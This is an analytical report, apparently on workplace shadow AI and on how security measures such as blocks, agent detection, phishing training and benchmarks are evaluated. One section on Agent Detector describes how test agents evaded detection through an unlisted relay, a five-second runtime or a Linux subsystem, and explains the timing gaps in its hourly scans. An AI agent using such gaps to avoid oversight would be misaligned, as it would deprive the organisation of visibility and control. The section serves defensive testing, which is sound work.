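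Prompts tripled over the same year, so oversharing fell from about 8.0 to 6.6 cases per 1,000 prompts even though the total more than doubled. An approved assistant connected to the personnel folder can reveal a colleague's salary if someone set the folder's permissions too loosely, which a public chatbot with no link to the company's files can't do. Moving staff to the approved assistant therefore removes one way for data to be exposed but adds another. The new one may do less damage, since the information often stays within the company.

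The other harm is wrong output. A managed account changes who can administer the conversation but doesn't affect whether the answer is true, and a network log doesn't show whether a figure is correct or invented. Maiberg (2026), in *'Sloppenheimer'*, describes a Slack channel where Amazon employees share memes about a faulty AI coding product that the company built and wanted staff to use. The memes don't give an error rate.

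Approved tools can waste money, too. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* that one failed deployment of Anthropic's Claude at Amazon cost $1.8 million and went unnoticed for nearly five months. The deployment would have looked like successful adoption on a dashboard that counts usage.

### When staff inflate the number

Adoption is also unusually easy to fake, as Amazon employees showed by giving AI agents pointless tasks. Meta's experience suggests that staff will compete even without a target from management. An employee there built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that ranked about 85,000 workers by tokens used, according to *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026). In 30 days the total passed 60 trillion tokens, or roughly 700 million per worker. The leaderboard disappeared after press coverage, but Meta's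 technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, defended heavy use. He said his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was 5 to 10 times more productive.

Promises not to use the figures don't remove the pressure. Several Amazon employees told the Financial Times that, despite the company's assurance, they worried managers were watching their token counts.

Amazon's October memo tries to discourage competition over the numbers. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) reports that the memo advises managers to find out why teams in the lowest tenth aren't using AI effectively, and to check whether heavy use in the top tenth brings matching gains in delivery. The memo also says that engineers who aren't helped by the tools should document why, and it treats this as useful information, not as a fault.

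This is a better use of the metric, because people discuss a low number instead of using it as a ranking. The memo's defense of the metric, that it correlates with useful output, is weaker because stronger teams may adopt new tools earlier, which would produce the same correlation.

*Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta, Uber and AT&T now cap employees' AI use after a year of encouraging it. At Microsoft, some employees spent $10,000 to $28,000 a month on tokens, against a median of $300, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft cracks down on employee AI use*. A cap may reduce waste, but it gives heavy users a reason to finish their work on personal accounts, which would raise the risk even as the company's spending fell.

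### Do blocks stop people or move them?

Organizations can also make unapproved tools harder to reach by blocking them. Nine in ten organizations in Netskope's data actively block at least one AI application, up from eight in ten a year earlier, according to ITPro. The average organization blocks ten. A block counts as active only if it has stopped someone who tried to use the application, which makes this a better measure than a count of rules. The applications most often blocked are ZeroGPT, a detector of AI-written text that often requires users to submit whole documents, and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek.

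Netskope concludes that blocks have generally been very effective. Its evidence is that the number of AI applications it tracks grew from 317 to more than 1,600 in a year, while the number in use at the average organization rose only from 6 to 8.

That comparison doesn't justify the conclusion. The fivefold growth is in Netskope's catalog, not in what employees wanted to use, and most people would ignore most of 1,600 applications even on an open network. In the top 1% of organizations, where Netskope describes controls as more lax, the number of applications in use rose from 47 to 89, less than double. If use grew far more slowly than the catalog even there, something other than blocking explains much of the gap.

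The number of applications in use is also a poor measure of data leakage. If an employee finds DeepSeek blocked and pastes a contract into a personal ChatGPT account instead, the count falls but just as much data leaks. If she does this on her phone, the telemetry records nothing and the block looks like a complete success.

Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023 over privacy concerns, and the ban gives some direct evidence of displacement. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a code-sharing site, to compare the change in Italian developers' output with the change elsewhere in Europe over the same days. This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out anything that affected both groups equally. Italian output fell by around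 50% in the first two business days of the ban and then recovered.

They also examined Google searches and the use of Tor, software that hides where a user is connecting from. For this analysis they used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries that resembled Italy before the ban, to estimate what would have happened without the ban. Use of circumvention tools rose. The recovery in output fits with developers getting around the ban, though they may also have gone back to working without ChatGPT.

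The study covers a short period. It is dated 20 April 2023, eight days before OpenAI restored the service after meeting the regulator's demands (Fortune, 2023). Its estimate of the drop in output is also provisional, because the same economists replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). The newer paper examines the quality of code as well as its quantity and finds, as its title indicates, effects that differ between users.

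The result carries over to companies only in part. Evading a company's block is easier than evading a national one, since an employee needs only a phone. But employers can discipline staff who evade a block, and they can offer an approved alternative, which the Italian authority did not. The Italian data show that some demand remains after a block, but not how many people got around the ban or what they typed. A company that sees its traffic to a chatbot drop to zero therefore can't be sure that employees have stopped using it.

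Like some of the Australian infrastructure staff, Canale and Soulis worry that blocking AI tools leads people to use them on personal devices. They give this as a reason for their software's design but did not measure it.

### Detecting agents on company laptops

If blocks move AI use out of sight, finding it becomes more important. AI agents, programs in which a language model acts on a computer as well as answering questions, are the hardest to find. An employee can write one in a few dozen lines of code, so there may be no product to put on a list. In November 2026 Canale and Soulis tested Agent Detector, an open-source program that looks for agents on Windows computers. It combines several clues, chiefly whether a program is connected to a known AI service and whether it also runs commands on the machine.

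They built 12 artificial agents and 9 harmless workloads and ran everything five times on one laptop. Three of the harmless programs behaved exactly like agents but talked to services that had nothing to do with AI. For comparison, the researchers also tried a list of known program names and two simpler rules based on behavior alone. The results for an ordinary user account, counting an agent as caught if the detector found it in most runs, were:

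| Method | Agents caught, of 12 | Harmless programs flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| List of known program names | 0 | 0 |
| Rule for script-running programs that hold a web connection and run commands | 9 | 4 |
| Same rule for any program | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

With administrator rights, Agent Detector caught 11 agents. Two of the 12 detections occurred in only three of the five runs, and with so few agents, a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%. The researchers had corrected the program after earlier versions failed on some of these same cases, so the test overstates its performance.

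Three more agents, designed to test known limits, all escaped detection. One reached its model through an unlisted relay, one ran for only five seconds, and one ran inside a Linux system on the same laptop. An agent that connected intermittently appeared in 15 of 40 scans run at random times.

Timing matters most in practice. Many AI providers share internet addresses with unrelated services, so Agent Detector identifies them from Windows's temporary record of recently looked-up names, where entries expire after one to five minutes. The test scans came seconds after each agent started, but the program normally scans once an hour. If an agent opens a single connection at a random moment and keeps it open, an hourly scan has at most about a one in 12 chance of catching it before the entry expires. Anthropic's service doesn't have this problem, because it uses its own published addresses.

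Agent Detector also ignores AI connections made by web browsers, so it wouldn't detect a clerk pasting a citizen's health details into a chatbot on a web page. A company could find no unsanctioned agents on its laptops while most of its shadow AI remained undetected.

When the program finds an unapproved tool, it leaves it running and shows the user a notice to accept. Canale and Soulis point out that the logged acceptance doesn't prove that anyone read the text, so the number of accepted notices measures only activity. Measuring behavior would require checking whether the tool is still there at later scans and comparing the results with laptops where the program detects tools without showing a notice. The software has a silent mode, which the researchers propose to use in a field study of how common such agents are. If that study delayed the notice for a random half of the laptops, it could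 also measure whether the notice changes what people do.

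## Do training and written policies change what employees do?

Security training clearly improves what employees know, but in the largest trials it made little difference to what they did. In one, staff trained after clicking a fake phishing email later clicked slightly less often than untrained colleagues, and in another they clicked slightly more often. Short warnings on suspicious emails worked far better. These trials all concern phishing. The evidence on AI policies is weaker, and includes a survey that links them to slightly better knowledge of how ChatGPT handles data.

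### Knowledge improves more than behavior

The Leiden meta-analysis mentioned earlier, *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024), pooled 69 studies of security training. The studies measured outcomes ranging from quiz scores to clicks, so the researchers converted the results to a common unit called d. To calculate d, they divided the difference between the trained and untrained averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary. If quiz scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and training raises the average by 5, d is 0.5.

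| Outcome | d | 95% interval | Share of untrained people whom the average trained person outperforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 0.75 | 0.58 to 0.92 | 77% |
| Attitudes, knowledge and other predictors of behavior | 1.02 | 0.58 to 1.46 | 85% |
| Behavior | 0.36 | −0.09 to 0.80 | 64% |

The last column assumes that results follow a bell curve. Training with no effect would score 50% there.

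The interval for behavior runs from just below zero to 0.80, so the data are compatible with training having no effect or a large one. Prümmer and colleagues interpret this as a "clear inability of current training approaches to change behaviour", but the interval is too wide to support that claim. The gap between 1.02 and 0.36 is only about two standard errors, if the two estimates are independent. It is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

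Some of the evidence on behavior is also weaker because it relies on self-reports. According to Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog's *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs*, 48 of the studies measured predictors such as knowledge or intentions, and 33 measured behavior, either objectively (by click rates, for example) or by asking participants what they did. People who have just finished a course know which answer their trainer hopes for, so self-reports probably overstate the training's effect.

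The Leiden team also compared teaching methods. Games and presentations had larger effects than discussions, but the differences could be due to chance, and combining several methods didn't clearly help. The team speculates that trainers teach every security habit the same way, although choosing a password and spotting a fake email may call for different practice. If that is right, a single half-hour course on "responsible AI use" that covers pasted data, invented figures and copyright would have the same problem.

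### The UC San Diego Health trial

A meta-analysis mixes strong and weak studies, so a large randomized trial in a real workplace is a useful check. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analyzed such a trial at UC San Diego Health, a large US healthcare organization. Between January and October 2023, 19,789 employees received eight monthly rounds of simulated phishing, which are fake malicious emails that employers use to test staff. Employees who clicked the link failed the test.

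The organization also required everyone to take an annual online security course, with videos and quizzes that dealt heavily with phishing. Its HR system reassigned the course 365 days after an employee last finished it, so in any given month some people had just taken it, some had taken it half a year earlier, and others were overdue. Earlier studies had found that quiz scores fall back to their old level within about four to six months. If the course helped and its lessons faded in the same way, people who had taken it recently should have clicked less.

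Employees who had taken the course longer ago were not more likely to click. For each additional 30 days since the course, the odds of clicking (the probability of clicking divided by the probability of not clicking) changed by a ratio of 0.998, with an interval from 0.996 to 1.000. Fading lessons would have pushed the ratio above 1. Over a year, the estimate implies about 2% lower odds for the people who took the course longest ago, a trivial difference in the opposite direction from what fading would produce.

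This part of the study had no untrained group, because the course was compulsory, so the flat line could mean either that the lessons never faded or that the course taught nothing. Ho and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely, given how quickly quiz scores decline. The organization's records would still have looked good, because on average 84% of employees were up to date with the course at any time.

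The other half of the study did have a control group, and tested embedded training, which is instruction that appears right after an employee clicks a simulated phishing link. The organization randomly assigned employees to five groups of about 3,950 for all eight months. The control group saw a "404" error page, as if the link were broken. The other four groups saw training pages that were either standard or tailored to the phishing email, and either static (a page of tips) or interactive (questions to answer).

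| Page shown after a click | Click rate | Training sessions completed |
|---|---|---|
| Error page (control group) | 13.8% | none offered |
| Standard tips | 12.2% | 32.6% |
| Standard questions | 11.9% | 15.6% |
| Tips about the email just clicked | 12.0% | 24.2% |
| Questions about the email just clicked | 12.1% | 23.5% |

The click rates are plain averages over the ten different emails the organization used. Far more people fell for some emails than others, so without a control group receiving the same ones, month-to-month changes in clicks would have been almost useless for judging the training.

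The trained groups and the control group differed by an average of 1.7 percentage points. A model that adjusted for the email, the month and each person's earlier failures gave an odds ratio of 0.905, with an interval from 0.863 to 0.950. The benefit is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. Converting the odds ratio with a standard formula gives a d of about 0.06, less than a fifth of the Leiden average for behavior.

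An attacker would hardly notice the difference in click rates. If someone sends the same phishing email to ten employees who each decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks is 77% at the control group's rate and 72% at the trained groups' rate.

The click data also help explain why the effect was so small. Embedded training reaches only people who click, and over half of their sessions ended within 10 seconds. Across the four formats, between 37% and 51% of sessions registered zero seconds on the page, although software that blocks web scripts may have caused some of the zeros. Employees completed the training in 24% of sessions.

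The four groups generated 15,332 training sessions. About 9,000 of their roughly 15,800 members saw a training page at least once, so more than four in ten never saw one. Only about 3,700 sessions ended in completion, so at most 23% of members finished even one in eight months. An organization could accurately report "15,332 training sessions delivered," but that number measures activity and has very little to do with learning.

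Ho and colleagues suggest that employees complete few training sessions because they treat security as secondary to the work they sat down to do. Boredom with repeated training doesn't seem to be the reason, since employees completed 23% of first sessions and 24% of later ones.

The trial covered one organization and counted clicks, not passwords entered. The error page may also have made some people in the control group suspicious, which would have hidden part of the training's benefit. But they probably learned little from a page that didn't mention phishing.

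### The ETH Zurich trial

An earlier trial in a different industry found a small effect in the opposite direction. For *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) worked with a company of more than 56,000 people in logistics, finance, transport and IT services. From July 2019 to October 2020, the company sent each of 14,733 randomly chosen employees eight simulated phishing emails, in random order and at random times.

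The company randomly assigned the participants to 12 groups, one for each combination of three settings. Participants saw either no warning above the email, a short one, or a detailed one that listed reasons for suspicion. If they fell for an email, they either did or didn't see a training page. If they reported an email as suspicious, they either always learned whether they had been right or heard back only when the email was harmless.

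The researchers counted clicks and "dangerous actions", such as entering a password on the fake website or enabling macros (small programs inside a document) in an attachment. The two comparisons in the table below cover the same employees, grouped differently.

| Setting | Clicks | Clicks as a share of emails | Dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training page | 3,087 | 5.2% | 2,155 |
| Training page | 3,593 | 6.1% | 2,730 |
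| No warning | 3,964 | 10.1% | 2,994 |
| Short warning | 1,427 | 3.6% | 998 |
| Detailed warning | 1,289 | 3.3% | 893 |

Employees who could see the training page clicked on test emails 16% more often than those who couldn't, and took 27% more dangerous actions. The page could affect only people who had already failed a test, so repeat failures are the clearest sign of its effect. In the training groups, 801 employees clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the other groups.

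The researchers used a questionnaire to look for reasons why the training page had made people worse at spotting phishing. Of the respondents who remembered the page, 43% agreed that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the page was a security system stopping a real attack. But only 151 of the 1,000 employees who received the questionnaire completed it, so this explanation is more a plausible guess than a finding.

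The effect was small in both studies, with about one percentage point more clicks in Zurich and 1.7 points fewer in San Diego. The Zurich result is weak evidence that training generally does harm, because the company used one static page that nobody had to read, and the San Diego trial suggests that most people wouldn't have read it.

The warnings cut clicks by about two-thirds, a much bigger effect than the training had in either trial. The detailed warning was not significantly better than the short one. A warning reaches every recipient, including those who have never failed a test, and it appears while the employee is deciding whether to click.

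The experiment probably inflated the result because the company put warnings only on the simulated phishing emails, never on legitimate emails that looked suspicious. An employee who noticed this could treat a warning as proof of phishing. A real email filter flags some legitimate emails and misses some phishing, so its warnings would be less reliable and employees would probably heed them less.

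Staff in the trial also had a button for reporting suspicious emails. About 10% of the reports of simulated emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. From these figures, Lain and colleagues estimate that if a phishing campaign hit 100 people in a company of 1,000, the company would receive between 8 and 25 reports, very probably one of them within five minutes. This is a projection, because the simulated emails arrived at scattered times rather than in one wave.

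Evidence from real attacks supports it. In the last five months of the 15-month study, employees reported 918 genuine phishing emails. By searching for similar messages, the researchers found 252 large campaigns totaling 28,830 emails. Reporting didn't decline over the study. Software sorted most of the reports, leaving the IT department about one and a half emails a day to judge by hand.

One employee who reports a phishing email can protect the rest if the company acts quickly enough, so reporting can help without changing everyone's behavior. Training prevents a click only if it works on the person who would otherwise have clicked. Ho and colleagues didn't examine whether training makes people report faster, so their trial could have missed a benefit there.

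### Is it the lesson or the reminder?

Failing a phishing test offers an employee a lesson, reminds them that phishing exists, and may make them worry that their boss will find out. In a second experiment, the ETH group tried to separate these effects among 4,554 employees of a company in Switzerland (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024, *Content, Nudges and Incentives*). The company sent them three simulated phishing emails over six weeks between August and October 2021.

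Some employees who failed a test saw a training page. Others received an email the next morning warning that another failure would mean mandatory training. A third group got both, and the control group got neither and never learned that it had failed. The table shows how many of the employees who entered a password on at least one fake website did so again.

| Response to a failed test | Employees who failed at least once | Failed two tests | Failed all three |
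|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control group) | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Warning email | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Both | 143 | 13.3% | 0.7% |

The training page and the warning email each worked better than nothing. They did not differ significantly in passwords entered, but employees who received the email clicked on fewer later links than those who saw the training page. Adding the training page to the email did not significantly improve results. Lain and colleagues conclude that training works as a periodic reminder and that its content adds little.

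Interviews with 25 participants support the second half of that conclusion. Almost all who remembered the training page said they hadn't gone through it, often for lack of time. The few who had read it felt they already knew what it contained, although they had fallen for all three emails. Their problem seems to have been inattention, and one described clicking through a mass of messages just to get to the next one.

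The evidence that the benefit comes from a reminder is weaker. The warning email threatened a consequence and was copied to the employee's manager, so fear of embarrassment could explain its effect just as well as a refreshed memory. The researchers acknowledge that they never tested a reminder on its own. The numbers are also small. In the last column, the difference between the control group and the training page is ten people versus one.

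If the reminder explanation is right, it could also account for the disagreement between the two ETH studies. In the earlier trial, emails came about two months apart, and any extra alertness may have worn off in between, while in the later one they came about every two weeks. Testing this would require randomly assigning some employees to receive emails more often than others, which neither study did.

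The 2024 study also tested two popular ways to make training more effective. The company required employees who had failed twice to take the training, which their managers then checked. They did no better than comparable employees who had no training. The company also promised some staff a box of chocolates for correctly reporting a phishing email, but they reported no more than the others.

### The case for training

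The best evidence for training in the San Diego data is that, among employees who received the interactive format, those who had completed at least one session had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than those who hadn't.

Employees who finished the interactive training may have done better because they were more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues point out that employees who finished the static pages showed no such advantage, and that both formats should have shown one if careful people simply finish whatever training they receive. This is reasonable, but it assumes that both formats attract the same kind of finisher. Answering every question takes more effort than scrolling to the end of a page, and in the standard versions, half as many people finished the interactive training as the static pages, so finishing it may be a stronger sign of conscientiousness.

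Comparing employees by the group they were randomly assigned to is fairer, because the result doesn't depend on who finished the training. As the first table for that trial shows, employees assigned to interactive training clicked about as often as those assigned to static training, presumably because so few completed the interactive version. Even if everyone had finished it and gained the full 19% reduction, the average click rate would have fallen from about 12% to about 10%.

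Self-selection also weakens the case against training. Employees who completed several static sessions had 18.5% higher odds of failing again for each additional session. But only people who keep failing get the chance to complete several sessions, so the pattern may reflect differences between employees rather than an effect of the training.

Earlier research found more benefit from training. *A systematic review of current cybersecurity training methods* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2023) found promising results for behavior across the literature. Ho and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the earlier studies' methods. Many took place in laboratories, where volunteers might spend 15 minutes on material that employees close in seconds. Others tracked a company's click rate over time without a control group, so easier test emails could produce an apparent improvement.

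The randomized workplace trials are less encouraging. Besides the two large ones, Ho and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Caputo and colleagues found no significant difference between trained and untrained employees over three rounds of tests. Cybersecurity Dive also reports on a 2019 study of more than 5,400 healthcare staff. After 15 simulated phishing campaigns, the employer required training for anyone who had clicked in at least five. The training made no substantial difference over the next five campaigns, and these employees remained more likely to click than their colleagues.

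A defender of training can reply that all of these trials tested poor training. Arun Vishwanath, a researcher and consultant who harshly criticizes existing courses, told Cybersecurity Dive that researchers should put more effort into fixing flawed training than into criticizing programs that many regulated companies have to run. He thinks current courses pass on information without correcting habits or mistaken beliefs about risk. Ho and colleagues accept that something quite different, such as live instructors who explain each person's mistakes, might work much better, but they doubt that employers could afford it at scale.

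That reply is fair as a point about research, but it is little help to an employer that has already bought an ordinary course, because the trials tested products and practices in common use. Showing that a particular course is better than those would require a control group.

### Written AI policies and what employees know

The nearest AI equivalent to the quiz studies is *Chat First, Worry Later* (Nirschl, Glas and colleagues, 2026), a University of Regensburg survey of 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT at work. Of these, 103 said their employer had a policy on generative AI, and the other 121 said it had none or that they knew of none. The most common policy, which 47 of the 103 reported, was to remove identifying details from anything they typed into ChatGPT.

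The researchers then gave everyone 11 true-or-false statements about how ChatGPT stores and processes data, based on OpenAI's published privacy policies. The average participant got 36% right, with "unsure" counting as wrong. Nine in ten wrongly believed that OpenAI guaranteed to anonymize their personal information.

People at organizations with a policy scored somewhat higher. The standardized coefficient was 0.15, or roughly 5 percentage points, a little over half a question out of 11. Even this group averaged less than 40%, so if people learned anything from the policies, they learned very little.

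The survey can't show that policies changed what employees did. Nirschl and colleagues note that organizations with policies may already have been more alert to privacy risks. Employees interested in data protection may also have been more likely to notice that their company had a policy. The survey included only people who used ChatGPT for work, so it left out anyone whom a policy had persuaded to stop. It also took place when the company version of ChatGPT was only five months old, before managed accounts were widespread.

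The study measured behavior by how often people used ChatGPT and for how many kinds of task. People with a policy used it for a wider range of tasks, which the researchers took as a sign that rules give people the confidence to explore. But it is equally possible that organizations write policies because their staff already use ChatGPT for many tasks. Neither measure shows whether anyone put customer data into a prompt, which the most common rules were meant to prevent.

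Nirschl and colleagues recommend mandatory, practical training for all employees, along with some restrictions on use. Both may be sensible, but their survey didn't test the effect of training. Only 12 participants worked somewhere that required training or similar measures before letting people use AI.

### What the EU's AI-literacy duty asks for

Many European employers train their staff in AI because the law requires it. Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025 to organizations that provide AI systems or use them professionally. The European Commission's *AI Literacy* explains that the original version of the article required these organizations to take measures to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff who work with those systems. AI literacy means the knowledge and skills to use AI in an informed way and an awareness of its opportunities, risks and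 possible harms.

The EU's softer AI literacy duty took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) now requires organizations to take measures to support the development of AI literacy among their staff. According to its preamble, a strict duty to ensure a sufficient level didn't suit every kind of organization and burdened smaller firms in particular. Employers no longer have to guarantee that every individual reaches a certain level of competence, according to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026).

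Employers need only modest evidence of their AI literacy efforts. According to the European Commission's guidance, quoted in Provimedia's *AI Literacy under Article 4 of the EU AI Act*, "there is no need for a certificate" and organizations can keep an internal record of training and other initiatives. The Commission expects a program, at a minimum, to give staff a general understanding of AI and to take account of the organization's role, the risks of the systems it uses, and what its staff already know, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy*. Only asking staff to read a tool's instructions may not be enough.

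But the guidance prescribes no curriculum, assessment or certification, as interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* notes. The Commission first published the guidance when the duty was worded more strictly, and it has little reason to demand stronger proof now that the duty is weaker.

The law therefore accepts measures of activity. The old wording at least referred to a result, a sufficient level of literacy, although an employer could document its efforts without testing anyone. The new wording refers only to the effort. Even a perfect literacy score would measure knowledge, which security training has improved far more readily than behavior.

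The duty's wording is defensible because an inspector can check whether a company ran a course far more easily than whether the course changed anything, and because the EU also wants people to use AI well, which is a broader aim than preventing leaks. But an employer can't take compliance with Article 4 as a sign that its staff handle data more carefully. If the San Diego organization's courses had covered AI literacy, its training records would have looked exemplary under Article 4.

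### How far the phishing results carry over to AI

None of the phishing trials measured what employees type into an AI tool. Their results apply to AI only to the extent that carelessly clicking a link resembles carelessly pasting text into an AI tool. Some differences between the two suggest that training would affect AI use more than it affected clicking, and others suggest it would affect it less.

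Training could do more for AI use than it does for phishing. The Zurich interviewees who kept failing tests knew the warning signs but weren't paying attention, so another lesson would have taught them little. With AI, part of the problem may be that employees don't understand the risks. An employee who believes that ChatGPT anonymizes everything could change her behavior once she learns that it doesn't. If such misunderstandings are why most customer data ends up in personal accounts, a short, accurate explanation might help more than any phishing course has.

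Employees' motives, however, suggest that training would do less to change AI use than to prevent phishing. An employee who spots a phishing email has no reason to click, but one who pastes a client's contract into a chatbot gets a summary in return and may know which rule she is breaking. For people who use AI while believing that company policy forbids it, as most of PagerDuty's respondents had, a course that explains the policy would repeat what they already know.

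A company could adapt the threatening emails in the 2024 study to AI use by writing to an employee, with the manager copied in, the morning after data-loss prevention software blocks a paste into a chatbot. This might well reduce repeated attempts on the company laptop. But a chatbot conversation, unlike a phishing test, can move to a private phone, so the company would have to check whether employees had stopped or had only switched to a device it doesn't monitor.

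Warnings inside the tool look like the most promising idea to borrow. Like the Zurich warnings, a pop-up that appears as someone pastes customer data reaches them at the moment of decision. It could also link to the approved assistant, so the employee has another way to get the summary. The main obstacle is accuracy, because the Zurich warnings were never wrong and a pop-up might be.

Suppose a company's staff make 1,000 pastes into AI tools in a month, and 20 of them contain customer data. If the warning software catches 80% of those 20 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it will show 65 warnings, of which 16 are correct and 49 are false. Employees would soon learn that about three in four warnings are wrong, and many would start clicking past all of them. To find out whether its warnings work, a company therefore needs to count how often people go ahead anyway, separately for correct and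 false warnings, and compare those rates with a randomly chosen group for whom the software detects the data but shows no warning.

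## What does a phishing-test click rate measure?

The click rate from simulated phishing is the best-studied measure of behavior in workplace security, but it depends heavily on which email the employer sent. Without a control group, the employer therefore usually can't attribute a change in the rate to a change in staff behavior.

The click rate also depends on the period it covers. In the UC San Diego Health trial, 9.7% of employees clicked in the first month, and 56% clicked at least once within eight months. A security department could accurately report either figure.

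### How to produce a 94% improvement without training anyone

Ho and colleagues published the click rate for each of the ten emails in the trial, both for everyone and for the untrained control group.

| Subject of the email | Recipients | Click rate, everyone | Click rate, control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 4,931 | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| Login account problem | 12,720 | 1.9% | 3.4% |
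| Benefits enrollment | 14,691 | 7.6% | 9.0% |
| Shared Microsoft document | 15,683 | 9.0% | 9.6% |
| Shared OneDrive document | 18,438 | 9.2% | 9.9% |
| DocuSign request | 23,526 | 9.6% | 11.1% |
| Building evacuation | 17,359 | 10.3% | 11.7% |
| Traffic ticket | 17,676 | 18.6% | 20.4% |
| Dress code | 4,954 | 27.7% | 30.0% |
| Vacation policy | 17,923 | 30.8% | 31.0% |

If a firm sends the vacation email in January and the password email in December, its click rate falls from 30.8% to 1.8%, a 94% reduction, even without any training in between. If it sends them in the opposite order, the rate rises seventeenfold. Either change is far larger than the 1.7-point effect of training in the trial.

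Between those two emails, the click rate fell from 31.0% to 1.6% in the San Diego control group and from an average of 30.8% to 1.9% in the four trained groups. The drop was as large without training, so training can't be the reason for the apparent improvement.

A company can't reliably guess an email's difficulty from its topic. The benefits-enrollment and vacation emails both concerned staff benefits, but one caught four times as many people as the other. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues sent 31 different emails to more than 1,300 employees of 20 companies with the same owner. Their email about unused vacation days caught only 2.9% of recipients, while their fake notification from the work-tracking software Jira caught 36.0%.

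Tóth and colleagues conclude that mandatory training and regular tests halved the rate of successful attacks within six months. They may be right, but the companies trained everyone, so no untrained staff received the same emails for comparison. Vacations may also have contributed to the drop, because the companies' owner requires staff to take time off in July and August, when fewer people read email.

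A company that wants to train everyone can cancel out the difference in difficulty between the two emails. It sends both emails in both months, each to a random half of the staff, and swaps the halves in the second month. The two monthly averages are then comparable, but the company still can't separate the effect of the training from the effects of other changes that year, such as news of a competitor's hack.

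### Vendors' before-and-after benchmarks

KnowBe4, which sells security training and phishing tests, reports that the average share of employees who fall for a test is 33.2% before training, 20.1% within 90 days of it, and 4.2% after a year (*2026 Phishing by Industry Benchmarking Report*, 2026). The company calls this an 87% reduction. In a press release on the same day, KnowBe4 (2026) gave the reduction as 79%, which is measured from the 90-day figure, not the baseline.

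Both documents attribute the 29-point fall to the training. The randomized trials described earlier found effects of one or two points in either direction, so a fall that large needs more explanation than training alone. KnowBe4's published method has three phases of testing, but it has no untrained comparison group and does not match emails for difficulty.

Part of the fall in click rates may come from how failures were counted. In KnowBe4's *Phishing by Industry Benchmarking Report* (2022), the baseline counted any failure before an employee completed training, while the one-year figure used only the last test of people who had trained at least a year earlier. Someone whose chance of clicking stays at 12% per test has a 32% chance of failing at least one of three tests, but only a 12% chance of failing the last one. The 2025 edition describes the baseline as a single initial simulation,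 so it may not have this problem.

The one-year figure also leaves out employees who have left and customers who have stopped using the product. If those groups clicked more than the people who remained, the rate would fall even if nobody changed their behavior.

The benchmark's baselines can change a lot without training. Between the 2021 and 2022 editions, the baseline for consulting firms with 1,000 or more employees rose from 28.4% to 52.2%. None of those employees had taken KnowBe4's training yet, so the rise must come from differences in the firms, people or emails tested.

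The benchmark's drop in click rate appears in every industry and every size of company, and in the 2025 edition the rate is still down after three years, at 3.6%. With 14.8 million users in the latest data, chance is a very unlikely explanation, but a large sample doesn't remove a bias that affects every company in the same way. UC San Diego Health used KnowBe4's annual security course, and its staff still clicked on an average of 12.7% of test emails, about three times the benchmark's one-year figure. This comparison is also imperfect, because the hospital ran its monthly tests through another vendor.

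KnowBe4 could settle the question by delaying training by three months for a random tenth of the employees at new customers and sending everyone the same test emails.

Benchmarks are also a poor way to compare companies. Fortra's *2025 Phishing Simulation Benchmark Report* gives a click rate of 5.42%. Verizon's 2026 data breach report gives a median of 1.4% for email simulations, according to Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR*. A company with a 4% click rate would look excellent next to KnowBe4's figure for untrained employees but poor next to Verizon's median.

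### The NIST Phish Scale

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed the Phish Scale so that organizations could account for how hard a phishing email is to spot. Raters judge each email on its cues and its premise alignment. Cues are visible flaws such as spelling mistakes, odd formatting or a suspicious web address. Premise alignment is how well the email's story fits the recipients' work, so a fake invoice would align closely for the accounts department and poorly for nurses. The hardest emails to spot have few cues and close alignment.

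*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) tested the scale at a US financial technology firm. Members of the firm's IT security staff rated the difficulty of 19 emails, and each of 12,511 employees received one of them. Employees clicked on 7.0% of the easy emails, 8.7% of the medium ones and 15.0% of the hard ones. At these rates, a firm that switched from hard emails to easy ones would cut its click rate by about half.

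The study was also a randomized trial of training, which employees completed in the three months before their test email:

| Training | Employees | Clicked | Reported the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 462 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Videos and a quiz | 6,023 | 10.6% | 9.5% |
| Videos, a quiz and interactive exercises | 6,026 | 10.4% | 9.9% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. An earlier poster by Rozema and Davis (2025), based on about 4,000 employees, found that interactive training raised reporting by 37% over the control group. In the full study the gap is about 11%, which could be due to chance.

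The study's weak point is its small control group. The firm needed most of its staff trained for regulatory reasons, so only 462 people went untrained. The results are compatible with trained employees having a click rate anywhere from about 2 percentage points lower to 3.5 points higher. The study is good evidence that the training didn't halve clicks, but it couldn't have detected the 1.7-point benefit found in San Diego.

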